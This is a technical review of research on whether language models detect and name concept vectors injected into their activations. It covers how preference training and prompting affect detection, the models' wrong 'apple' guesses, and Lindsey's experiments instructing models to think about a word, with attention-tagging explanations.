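One test would be to inject a vector at a single early token in Gemma 3 27B, ask Lindsey's question, and restore the clean outputs of either a group of heads or the layer-45 MLP. If attention only transports the signal, restoring the heads should eliminate detection of the early-token injection but have little effect when the vector is already at the last token. Restoring the MLP should reduce detection in both cases.

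## How training and prompting bring detection out

Comparing a model at successive stages of training shows when it becomes able to detect injections, even though no stage includes any. If detection required training on dialogues about AI and its inner life, it would probably be a by-product of how the model learned to talk about itself. The mechanism may be more general if training on unrelated material produces it.

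### What preference training adds

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares training stages in two models. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 42.3 percent of runs without an injection and on 39.5 to 41.7 percent of runs with one, at strengths up to 4, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. The post-trained version detected 38 percent of injections with no false positives.

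OLMo-3.1-32B shows more precisely when this changes, because its developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. The base model and the next checkpoint, after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), both claimed to detect thoughts on many clean runs. False positives fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference point.

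To find out which part of DPO matters, Macar and colleagues trained separate copies of the fine-tuned checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs in different ways. The score in the table is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Score | Injected runs with detection and correct naming |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned checkpoint) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
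| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Imitating the better answers only | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 | 1.0% |
| Developers' own DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |

A copy trained only to imitate the better answers still scored below zero, so seeing good answers isn't enough. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help that copy. Randomly shuffling the preferences, with the same answers and training method, removed nearly all of the effect, so the model must learn a consistent preference for better answers over worse ones. The exact formula matters less, because a different method that also contrasts the two answers scored +14.3.

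The negative scores are odd, because a model that detects nothing should score zero. The push towards indecision found in smaller models could explain them. Under injection, it would make a model that usually says yes say it less often, while a model that usually says no would say yes more often, which looks like detection. DPO might therefore produce a positive score in OLMo largely by changing its default answer from yes to no. The last column partly supports this reading. The developers' DPO checkpoint detected and named the concept slightly less often than the copy that only imitated better answers, so its higher score must come largely from making fewer false claims.

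In Gemma, post-training seems to change more than the default. The base model has a much weaker upside-down V than the post-trained model. When researchers replace or copy a layer's output, the MLP in layer 45 stands out in the post-trained model, but no single layer does in the base model. Macar and colleagues did not run this search in OLMo, so it isn't clear whether DPO gives OLMo a circuit like Gemma's.

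The training data did not need to be about AI or refusals. When the researchers trained on a single type of data, scores ranged from +3.8 for safety data to +14.9 for multilingual data. When they removed any one type, the score was still at least +8.3. This makes it unlikely that models learn to detect injections from example dialogues about their own thoughts. DPO's contribution seems to come from learning to choose between answers in general.

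However, detection is reliable only with some prompts. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles or removed the role labels, Gemma detected fewer injections but still had no false positives. When they recast the prompt as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state, Gemma reported injected thoughts when there were none. That may be reasonable in fiction, where the model is no longer answering for itself.

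DPO alone also doesn't account for most of Gemma's performance. Applied to Gemma's base model, it raised the score to +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for the official post-trained model. The result depended on a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy, and the value that worked best in OLMo gave −4.9 in Gemma. Macar and colleagues did not identify why contrastive training can raise the score. It may help by directly penalising unwarranted claims, whereas imitation never shows the model what to avoid.

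### Learned denial and the threshold for "yes"

Post-training may also hide some of the detection it makes possible, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. That would fit Godet's suggestion that small models are biased against saying they detect something.

When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse, detection at injection strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

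A lower threshold for answering yes could account for all of this. Suppose that each run produces an internal score, that injection raises the average score, and that the model answers yes whenever the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, rates of 63.8 and 7.3 percent put the two averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same distance between the averages, a threshold high enough to reduce detection to 10.8 percent would reduce the false positive rate to about 0.1 percent, which would be very hard to distinguish from the observed zero. The model may not have become any better at telling injected runs from clean ones. The layer-45 MLP also remained the most important one, as we would expect if the same circuit were still in use.

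The effect of weakening refusal varies between models. At the best layer and strength for each of five models, the gap between detection and false-positive rates widened by 14.6 points in OLMo and 58.2 in Gemma. Averaged over layers at strength 2, the gain was negligible in OLMo and 32.9 points in Gemma. A random change of the same size mostly gave no improvement.

The researchers also tested whether denial was responsible by training the same five models on about 1,000 preference pairs. In one set, the better answer said that the model had some functional counterpart to human inner states, and the worse answer denied it. At strength 2, training on this set improved the gap in all five models, and false positives stayed near zero. Training the models to use emotional language sharply increased false positives, and training them to hedge had no effect. The models' learned denials, rather than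 their general tone, therefore seem to suppress detection.

Besides lowering a threshold, training can also get more reports from an existing mechanism. Macar and colleagues trained a bias vector, a fixed vector that they add to one layer's output on every run. They used 400 concepts to train Gemma to answer "yes" and name the concept on injected runs, and to answer "no" on clean runs. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and false positives stayed at zero. The share of runs on which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

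The bias vector is identical on every run, so it carries no information about whether there is an injection. Detection must therefore come from Gemma's existing weights. A gain from adding this vector is stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a similar gain from retraining the whole model, which could build the detector from scratch.

The vector probably makes Gemma readier to give a confident answer, rather than better at knowing itself in general. This would help on injection tests because Gemma's usual mistake there is an unwarranted "no". The logit lens shows that the vector contains a direction that promotes "YES", and Gemma's replies to questions about introspection become much shorter and more assertive. On a test of general knowledge, Gemma mentioned a hint that had changed its answer in only 21.5 percent of cases, down from 37.5. It also recognised text that someone else had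 written in its name only 16.1 percent of the time, down from 36.3. If the vector had strengthened self-monitoring in general, these abilities should have improved, or at least not fallen so far.

### Prompts that change the answer

A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any detection it brings out must rely on components the model already had. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that at first appears unable to detect injections. Vogel injected a concept vector while the model processed the first message and its own short reply, then removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. By then, only the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens carried information about the injection, so attention had to bring that information forward.

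Vogel started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The forum summary, *small models can introspect too*, gives the probabilities for an injection of "cat". The last column shows the implied change in Δ, the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no".

| Text added to the first message | P("yes"), clean | P("yes"), injected | Change in Δ |
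|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| Explanation of how models could introspect | 0.757% | 53.125% | 5.0 |
| Explanation with the wrong injection location | 3.296% | 22.266% | 2.1 |
| Meaningless filler of equal length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 5.4 |

The summary concludes that the content of the explanation causes the effect, because the filler produced far fewer "yes" answers. But the injection's effect, measured by Δ, was at least as large with the filler as with the explanation. The probability of "yes" started much lower with the filler, so the same shift left it well short of a "yes" answer. The added text is also part of the message that receives the injection, so it gives the vector more tokens to alter. This may be why even meaningless text helped.

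Vogel's control for a general push towards "yes" has a similar weakness. On questions whose correct answer is no, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.001 to 0.005 percent. That is a small change in probability, but it corresponds to a change in Δ of about 1.6, more than on the detection question with no added text. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded, but it suggests that the tiny shift without an explanation, which Vogel calls subtle introspection, could be general indecision. The change of 5.0 with the explanation is much harder to attribute to indecision.

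Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, repeated the test on the same model with nine concepts and a wider range of prompts. Without added text, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. With a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of the original paper on injected thoughts, injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. The document increased injection's effect on Δ from roughly 0.4 to 4.4. A lower threshold would change where Δ starts but not how far injection moves it, so the document must make the model use the stored trace differently.

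Length explains only part of the gain. The researchers compared documents of similar length by accuracy, the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers. Accuracy was 70 percent with the document on introspection in language models and at most 57 percent with any other, including one about gardening and one about introspection in human psychology. With a poetic text about what stands out in the mind, the model said yes on 47 percent of runs without injection and less often on runs with it. The model's answer is therefore not a simple readout of a detector that works the same way in every context.

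The model also doesn't need a correct description of what the researchers did. When they falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights, accuracy with the introspection document was 84 percent, higher than with the true description. This suggests that the trace shows that something has changed but not how. Asking vaguely whether some concept "seems particularly salient" also worked well, with accuracy of at least 68 percent even without a document. The researchers acknowledge that the model could answer that question from the concept's presence alone, without noticing anything abnormal.

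Concept vectors raised "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while random vectors of the same length raised it by only 0.24. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by as much as 25.8 points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answer to the detection question, though not with the introspection document. Some of the smaller effects may therefore come from the model's uncertainty about the answer.

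### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens to estimate the model's answer at each layer. They had injected the concepts in layers 21 to 42 of 64, but injected and clean runs began to differ only around layer 48. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection came close to 100 percent. The probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

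This pattern could mean that the model detects the injection and the last layers suppress the report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage models from making unusual claims about themselves, that such claims may be rare in training text, or that an unfamiliar question may trigger a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations. They also consider Gemma's gate features a plausible counterpart to this suppression, since those features promote "No" in the later layers. But the last layers may be correcting an exaggerated signal rather than hiding an accurate one, and only an intervention on those layers could show which is happening.

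A prompt that improves one model's accuracy can lower another's. In Qwen2.5-72B, the introspection document raised accuracy from 55 to 88.6 percent, but other documents worked about as well. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because the model claimed to detect an injection on 97 percent of runs without one. A low detection rate under one prompt therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, and an encouraging prompt can produce false reports. These experiments all used open models, so they don't show whether Claude or other frontier models released in 2026 detect injections more reliably than Claude Opus 4.1 did.

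### Training a detector directly

Fine-tuning can raise detection rates much higher, but it changes the weights, so it may create a new detector. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9 to 95.5 percent, and it named 71.2 percent of the concepts. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 percent. None of the models gave a false positive on clean runs.

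The trained detector responds mainly to vectors that point in a similar direction to those used in training. The researchers computed vectors for the test concepts by several methods, scaled them to the same length, and measured their cosine similarity to the training vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, vectors with a similarity of at least 0.8 triggered detection about 90 percent of the time. At 0.7 the rate was 64 percent, and below 0.3 it was at most 9 percent.

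Rivera and Africa conclude that they found a geometric detector, one that responds to a particular family of directions, rather than a generic anomaly detector. But their training set partly guarantees this result, because it included random vectors as cases where the model should *not* report a concept injection. The model therefore learned to ignore some anomalies, and the finding is weak evidence of what a model without this training would notice.

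The trained model's internals offer some evidence about what it had before training. As an injected vector passes through Gemma 2 9B's later layers, its effect gradually turns towards a direction shared by all the concepts. The average cosine similarity with this direction rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last layer. A linear map with a constant added predicts the resulting change at the last layer well. Inserting the predicted change directly at that layer produced the same probability of detection as a normal injection.

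A similar map describes how injected vectors travel through the original model, but that map's output doesn't trigger a report in the fine-tuned model. Rivera and Africa infer that training redirects an existing computation. That may be true, but the original computation may have had nothing to do with detection. Any network has to carry a change forward, and training could have attached a report to the end of that ordinary process.

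Training Gemma 2 9B to detect vectors also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 73.9 to 51.1 percent and its score on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Detecting a vector didn't help the model resist it. Vectors that promoted a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 39.6 percent of the time after training, up from 14.1 percent before. The model's report of a vector seems to be an additional output that the rest of the computation doesn't use.

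The evidence that training creates a new mechanism is strongest in very small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama 1B to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, its accuracy rose from 9.6 percent, about chance, to 60.6 percent. The untrained model had reached only 15.4 percent even at its best setting, so it had little existing ability for training to bring out. Training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised the average only to 14.9 percent.

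The paper presents transfer to another task as evidence that the model learned a general way of reading its own activations. After training, Llama 1B correctly identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection 52.2 percent of the time, up from 30.2 percent; guessing would give 50 percent. It reached 100 percent at its best setting, so some of what it learned transferred, but on average the training mostly removed a bias towards the wrong answer.

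## Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Without special training, language models detect that a concept was injected into their activations more often than they name the concept. Such a model may have only a signal that something is unusual, which doesn't depend on what the researcher injected. Or some part of the model may also read the concept from the activations and pass it on to the report.

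Correct answers don't separate these possibilities well, because a bread vector makes the word "bread" likelier whether or not anything in the model has read it. Wrong answers are more informative. A model with only an alarm has to guess, so for any word that is wrong in both cases,

P(model guesses the word | bread injected) = P(model guesses the word | trumpets injected)

If the model has blurred access to the injected concept, its guesses should be close to that concept, such as "flour" for bread or "orchestra" for trumpets. If it instead has an alarm that detects a change, alongside ordinary steering (the effect of an added vector on the model's output), it should usually guess a default word and say the injected word only when the vector makes that word more likely than the default.

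### Two large models and 821 concepts

*Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, which Lederman and Mahowald first published in March 2026, has the largest collection of wrong guesses. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other common nouns. In Qwen, they injected every concept at five strengths in each of 15 layers, for 61,575 trials. Their main analysis of Llama covers four strengths in each of eight layers, or 26,272 trials.

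Claude 3 Haiku judged first whether each reply was coherent, and then whether it claimed to detect an injected thought. If it did, Haiku classified the named concept as correct, wrong or too vague to judge. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates from coherent replies only, so a high rate at a layer where most replies are garbled is based on only a few trials. Qwen's coherence dropped sharply for injections at layers 65 to 75.

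Qwen detected more than half of the injections at layer 30, but correctly named at most about 14 percent of the concepts at any layer. That figure is generous, because the grader was told to be "VERY lenient" and to accept "weather" for lightning or "hamburger" for food. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* used a stricter standard, searching a range of layers and strengths for replies that met Lindsey's full criterion, and found none.

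### Why so many apples?

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8 percent) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6 percent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent, although it makes up only about 3 in 100,000 words in a large count of everyday English.

The other wrong guesses also tended towards ordinary words. Lederman and Mahowald compared them with the injected concepts, using published ratings of how concrete and how pleasant people find each word. With "apple" excluded, Qwen's guesses averaged 4.06 for concreteness and 6.59 for pleasantness, compared with 3.70 and 5.79 for the injected concepts. Llama's guesses were also more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts, and more common in everyday language. Lederman and Mahowald call these guesses confabulations, a psychological term for made-up answers that a person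 gives sincerely.

Qwen may say "apple" because that is its default when it has to name something, but this doesn't explain why Llama says it. When asked to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent, though only 2.4 percent when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama gives "apple" a probability of 0.01 percent when asked to name a word and favors "Cloud".

Injection may make the models more likely to say "apple" whatever the concept. In the control for a general "yes" bias, injection often made Qwen claim a special interest in fruits, though none of the ten concepts in that test was a food (they included "statement", "editor" and "situation"). If many unrelated vectors make Qwen talk about fruit, "apple" is a side effect of injection and doesn't indicate which concept was injected. One check would be to start Qwen's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought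 is about" without injecting anything. If Qwen still said "apple", the word would be its default in that sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model had access to the content of an injected concept, its wrong guesses would be related to that concept, but the actual wrong guesses are unrelated. The grading partly guarantees this result, because the grader counted related words as correct and marked only clearly unrelated ones as wrong. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence against access to content, because it already counts related words as correct. If Qwen had even partial access to the concept, it should have scored above 14 percent under such lenient grading.

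### Inferring an injection from improbable text

An alarm doesn't have to monitor activations. Language models constantly estimate how likely the next token is, and a steered model makes these estimates with distorted expectations. A model steered towards bread expects text about bread, but the prompt is about neural networks. The surprise of a token is

surprise = −log P(token | earlier text)

As a made-up example, suppose the unaltered model gives a word in the question a probability of 0.2 and the steered model gives it 0.02. The word's surprise, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, rises from 1.6 to 3.9. A model that assigns such low probabilities to ordinary text, and has been told in the prompt that researchers inject thoughts on half of all trials, could reasonably infer that a thought has been injected. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching and compare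 it to realising that you are drunk because the world seems to spin.

The researchers asked the injected model about *another* model's transcript, which tests whether it judges only how odd the text looks. If so, it should say "yes" equally often about itself and the other model. With injections at some layers, it said "yes" much more often about itself. The gap reached 51 percentage points in Qwen, with an injection at layer 25 and strength 6, but no more than about 15 points in Llama. With injections at late layers and the highest strengths, Qwen said "yes" more often about the other model.

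The gap might instead arise because the model infers an injection from odd text in both cases but is more reluctant to attribute a strange state to someone else. Lederman and Mahowald call this a modesty bias and tested for it with the planted concept word, such as "Blood." in place of "Ok." A model with this bias should more readily take the odd word as a sign of injection in its own case. The table shows how often the models said "yes" when they had received no injection.

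| Question | Earlier reply is "Ok." | Earlier reply is the concept word |
|---|---|---|
| Did you receive an injection? | 0% | 0% |
| Did the other model receive one? | 0% | Qwen 58%, Llama 29% |

The models reasonably treated an unexplained "Blood." as a clue about the other model but never as a clue about themselves, which is the opposite of what a modesty bias predicts. The zeros in their own case may partly reflect learned denial, so they don't prove that the models ignored the clue.

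Adding injections to this test produced the best evidence of probability matching. When Lederman and Mahowald injected the planted concept into Qwen, its rate of "yes" about the other model fell from 58 percent to as low as 34 percent. This makes sense if steering a model towards blood makes the word "Blood." less improbable to it. A general push towards "yes" would have raised the rate, and a push towards indecision shouldn't have taken it below 50 percent. In Llama, however, the rate rose slightly.

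When the models judged themselves, the planted word made detection more common. Probability matching predicts fewer detections, because the text should now fit the model's altered expectations better. Probability matching also has little text to use here, because the injection begins just before the question and so alters the model's expectations for only that part of the prompt.

### Why the interpretation changed

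In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect injections both by probability matching and by "direct access" to their internal states. They took the gap between a model's judgments about itself and about another model as a sign of direct access. In April they published a revised version under the title *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, with an appendix explaining why they had lost confidence in that interpretation.

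However, the two prompts also differed in length and format. The question about another model came in a long prompt that quoted a whole conversation, while the question about the model itself came in a short live exchange. So the researchers wrote long versions about the model itself, quoting the same conversation but describing it as one between a researcher and "yourself". One version asked the model to answer based on its "current internals". With these long prompts, Qwen detected about as few early-layer injections as it had when asked about another model. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the length or format of the prompt.

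They also tried a short prompt about another model, "Chat", which took part in the conversation. Qwen said "yes" about Chat far more often than about the other model in the long prompt, though at many layers still significantly less often than about itself. This gap is some evidence for direct access, but Chat's unfamiliar role in the dialogue could also have affected the answers.

There is no reliable estimate of how much of the detection remains unexplained by probability matching. The 51-point gap is an overestimate because it includes the effect of the prompt. The evidence for probability matching is also somewhat weaker than before, because the revised version attributes "yes" answers about the other model to a general bias towards "yes" in questions of this kind, rather than to an inference from improbable text. The title now emphasises that the models can report that something happened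 but usually can't report what, a claim that doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Detection and naming depend on different layers

Gemma 3 27B also detects concepts under different conditions than it names them. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at different layers. Detection peaked with injections in the middle layers, but naming accuracy, measured with "yes" prefilled, kept rising as they moved the injection towards the late layers. Gemma was also better at naming the concepts it detected more often, but only with injections in the middle-to-late layers.

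Ordinary steering would explain why late injections favour naming, because a bread vector added near the end reaches the output almost unchanged. A "yes" in Gemma depends on the layer-45 MLP and the gate features, which an injection after those layers cannot affect.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows that steering alone can make a model name injected concepts accurately, even if the model hasn't detected an injection. The researchers injected concepts into the recurrent state of Mamba-3 and Nemotron, a memory that each model updates at every token. They also wrote the opening of the reply, including the "yes", up to "The thought is about the word". With "lightning" injected, both models ranked "lightning" as the likeliest next word. Without an injection, it ranked 18,967th in one and 25,338th in the other. Across all the words tested, the injected word ranked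 first in 49 of 101 cases in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. The paper notes that this doesn't demonstrate spontaneous detection, because the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves.

The timing of the guesses also suggests that Qwen picks a name while writing its reply. Lederman and Mahowald found that "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct guesses appeared after about 15 words with an injection at layer 20 and 43 words with one at layer 35. If Qwen had already identified the concept when it said "yes", the delay would have no obvious explanation. Steering that continues during the reply gives the concept more chances to come up as the reply gets longer, which also fits the steep drop in mentions of the concept when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt.

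Qwen's correct guesses were also inconsistent. The researchers repeated trials at four early layers and two strengths, which gave 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. Qwen named the concept correctly in every trial for only nine combinations.

Some of the difference between middle and late layers could come from the strength of the injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B are about 20 times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21. Multiplying these vectors by the same factor at every layer therefore makes later injections much larger. The residual stream usually grows too, so the relative disturbance may change less than the vector lengths do.

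The order of the detection and naming layers also varies between models. Qwen named injections correctly most often at layer 70, much later than the layers where it said "yes" far more often about itself than about another model. Llama's correct naming peaked at layer 30, slightly before the layers where this gap was largest. Many of Qwen's replies were also incoherent around layer 70. It is therefore fairly well established that detection and naming can occur separately, but not that detection always depends on earlier injections than naming.

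### Do the reports contain any information about the concept?

Gemma is better at naming concepts than the larger models. It gave the right name in 46.9 percent of its detections for the concepts it detected least often, and in 66.1 percent for those it detected at least 90 percent of the time. This increase suggests that detection and naming are at least partly related.

The connection could come from the vectors rather than from a shared mechanism. For 419 concepts, Macar and colleagues calculated how much each concept's vector would raise the score of its own word if sent straight to the output. Vectors that scored higher also tended to point further along the direction that separates detected concepts from missed ones (correlation 0.605). The same vectors may therefore be easier both to detect and to say, even if the process that produces the "yes" never passes the concept's identity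 to the process that names it.

Gemma sometimes denied having an injected thought while the concept seemed to influence its reply, as Claude did with "ocean". After denying the injected thought "mirrors", for example, it discussed the limits of self-perception.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide better evidence that reports depend on content, because they removed the injection before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about it. With a more informative prompt, the information shared between the nine injected concepts and the model's reports rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Identifying every concept correctly would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the reports carried about a third of the maximum. However, the traces that the injection left in the stored keys and values could have made the right word more likely without any part of the model identifying it as an injected thought.

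*Introspection or entropy* tests whether models can identify an injected concept without having to name it. Its author injected a concept such as "oceans" and asked, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" On other trials, he asked the same question after injecting an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". A model that can identify the injected concept should be more likely to say "yes" when the concepts match. None of the 14 open models showed a statistically significant difference.

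This is fairly direct evidence against access to content, but it has two weaknesses. First, the models on average detected injections no more often than a general shift in their answers would explain, and we can't expect a model to identify injections it can't detect. Second, the question mentions oceans, which makes an ocean vector less out of place than a masquerade vector. An anomaly detector might therefore respond more strongly to the mismatched concept and hide a real ability to recognise the matching one.

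For the large open models, the best explanation of the results is a detector that registers a change mostly without identifying it, combined with steering. This explains the wrong guesses of "apple", the late correct guesses, and why the models name the concept much less often once the injection stops. In Gemma, the detector seems to depend on several kinds of component, including features specific to the injected concept. These features could all reduce the activity of the same gate, so the "yes" would not show which concept caused it. Information about the concept could still reach the output by another route.

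It is harder to say whether this applies to Claude, because Lindsey's success rate combines detection with naming and so doesn't show how often Claude Opus 4.1 noticed an injection but misidentified it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls the effect apparently content-agnostic and reports finding no earlier work that combined the full set of controls in one measurement.

A useful test would be to ask the model about a property of the concept instead of its name. Researchers could inject "bread" or "trumpets", stop the injection before the question, and ask whether the injected thought was about something edible. A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it helps much less directly with answering "yes" or "no". To rule out a general bias towards "yes", researchers could also ask whether the thought was about something inedible. If the model answered both questions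 correctly, it would be using information about the concept rather than just repeating a word that the injection had made more likely.

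## Attention tagging and the instruction to think about a word

In the companion to his injection experiment, Lindsey told models to think about a word and measured whether their internal state changed. It did, which could mean that models have some control over what they think about. Lindsey speculates about a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction marks certain tokens so that attention heads attend to them more or less strongly. He also notes that controlling their internal state this way may not require models to have introspective awareness.

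### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

The prompt gives the model a sentence to write, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." It then says either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence", and tells the model to write nothing else. The reply is therefore the same text in both cases. Lindsey recorded the residual stream *h* on the tokens of the reply and compared it with the concept vector *v* for aquariums, which he made in the same way as for injection. He used cosine similarity:

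cos(*h*, *v*) = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|)

This value is high when the stream points in the concept's direction, regardless of the stream's magnitude. As a baseline, he made the same comparison with the vectors of unrelated words.

About two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1's layers, the representation of "aquariums" was strong when the model was told to think about the word and only slightly above zero when it was told not to. In 16 randomly chosen pairs of word and sentence, the word's representation often spiked on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones.

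Every Claude model tested represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most also represented it above baseline when told not to think about it. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the model's layers and narrowed towards the final ones. Earlier and less capable models typically had a larger gap, so a large gap is not a sign of a more sophisticated model.

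Promises and threats worked about as well as instructions. In Opus 4.1, "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" had nearly the same effect as "think", and changing "rewarded" to "punished" had nearly the same effect as "don't think". Other versions said that the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations.

Lindsey then tested whether positive or negative language near the word was enough to produce the gap. He used pairs such as "There is such a thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums", or "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These pairs produced much weaker gaps or none. The most informative control was "If *I* think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded" (or "punished"). It had little or no effect, although it differs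 by only one word from the prompt that worked. The model's state therefore depends on who is supposed to do the thinking, which a simple association between "aquariums" and "rewarded" can't explain.

### How a tag would work

The word's presence is easy to explain. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads read earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight, so these heads copy a little of "aquariums" to every later token. This would also happen after "don't think", because that instruction contains the word too.

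It is harder to explain why the instruction changes the strength of the representation. In Lindsey's proposal, the model computes how much attention a token deserves and stores the result in the token's key, along a direction that attracts or repels certain heads. If *t* is that direction and *b* is the size of the tag, a head's score for the token becomes

*q* · (*k* + *bt*) / √*d* = ordinary score + *b*(*q* · *t*) / √*d*

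A head whose query points along *t* attends more to the token when *b* is positive and less when *b* is negative. The value, which determines what the head copies, stays the same.

Suppose a head can read 20 tokens and gives them all the same score. Each gets 1/20 of its attention, or 5 percent. If a tag adds 2 to the score of one token, softmax multiplies that token's share by *e*² ≈ 7.4 before scaling all the shares to sum to one:

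7.4 / (7.4 + 19) ≈ 28 percent

A penalty of 2 has the opposite effect:

0.135 / (0.135 + 19) ≈ 0.7 percent

The head now copies about 40 times as much of the word after the bonus as after the penalty, although the prompts differ only slightly. If the tag doesn't affect other heads, they still put 5 percent of their attention on the word, which would keep the word above baseline after "don't think".

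The same tag can have very different effects on different tokens of the reply, which may explain the spikes. To copy a sentence, some heads have to find the next word in the original. If one of the other 19 tokens scores 4 higher than the rest because it is the next word to copy, a bonus of 2 gives "aquariums" only about 9 percent of the head's attention, instead of 28.

In smaller models, the attention heads that locate injected concepts depend more on altered keys than on altered queries. But a researcher causes those alterations, whereas a model told to think about a word would have to produce the tag itself from the meaning of the instruction.

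### Which tokens would carry the tag

Lindsey doesn't specify which tokens the model tags. The simplest choice would be the word "aquariums". This works for the direct instructions because "think about" and "don't think about" come before the word and can therefore affect its attention key.

This mechanism can't work for the reward and punishment prompts, because "rewarded" or "punished" comes after the word. A token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it, so "aquariums" has the same key in both prompts. Yet the two prompts changed the representation about as much as the direct instructions did.

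The tag could instead sit on a later token, such as "rewarded" or the full stop after it. Earlier heads would first have to copy "aquariums" to that token, so that later heads attending to it also retrieve the word. The instruction could also act through queries. The reply's tokens come after the whole prompt, so their queries can depend on the promised reward and match the unchanged key of "aquariums" better when a reward is promised. That would give the same result without any tag on a key.

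Lindsey gives the example that the model might tag the tokens of the sentence it is about to write. Each token in that sentence would then attend more to the earlier ones, which already contain a trace of "aquariums". The representation of "aquariums" should therefore grow stronger as the sentence goes on, whereas a tag on the prompt should have an effect from the sentence's first token. The spikes in his plots don't clearly fit a steady increase, but he did not average the plots by position to check.

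### Rival explanations and a test

The simplest alternative explanation is priming, in which any mention of a word makes the model represent it more strongly. Priming explains why the word's representation is often above baseline under "don't think". But priming alone predicts the same strength under "think" and "don't think", and the control phrasings make it unlikely that the surrounding words account for the difference.

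The model may instead be preparing to say the word. If so, the representation should make "aquariums" more likely as the next token, especially where the word could plausibly appear, such as after the end of the sentence. This explanation is hard to rule out because the concept vector itself probably makes the model more likely to say the word, so a high cosine similarity may partly measure readiness to say it. Lindsey thinks instructed thinking probably uses similar mechanisms to talking about a topic, and that tagging may have developed for requests to talk about one. Preparation and tagging are therefore compatible, since a model could prepare to talk about aquariums by tagging the word.

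The last layer seems to offer evidence about whether the model is preparing to say the word. In Claude 3 models, the word's representation stays above baseline there, and Lindsey compares it to a motor impulse. In Opus 4.1, it returns to baseline, so the thought is "silent" and has practically no effect on the output. Lindsey suggests that this return, which looks like deliberate suppression, may just reflect newer models' greater confidence about the next token, whose representation then drowns out everything else.

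This would be dilution of the kind considered for Gemma's gate features. Cosine similarity falls whenever the rest of the stream grows, even if the model has removed nothing. Measuring *h* · *v* without dividing by the stream's length would help distinguish removal from dilution.

The vector may also change its meaning in the last layer, where the residual stream mostly represents the next token. If a model answers "Tell me about aquariums" with "Aquariums are", its vector in that layer points towards the word, but the vector contains little information about aquariums if the model starts every answer the same way, for instance with a heading mark. Some of the difference between older and newer models could therefore come from how they start their answers.

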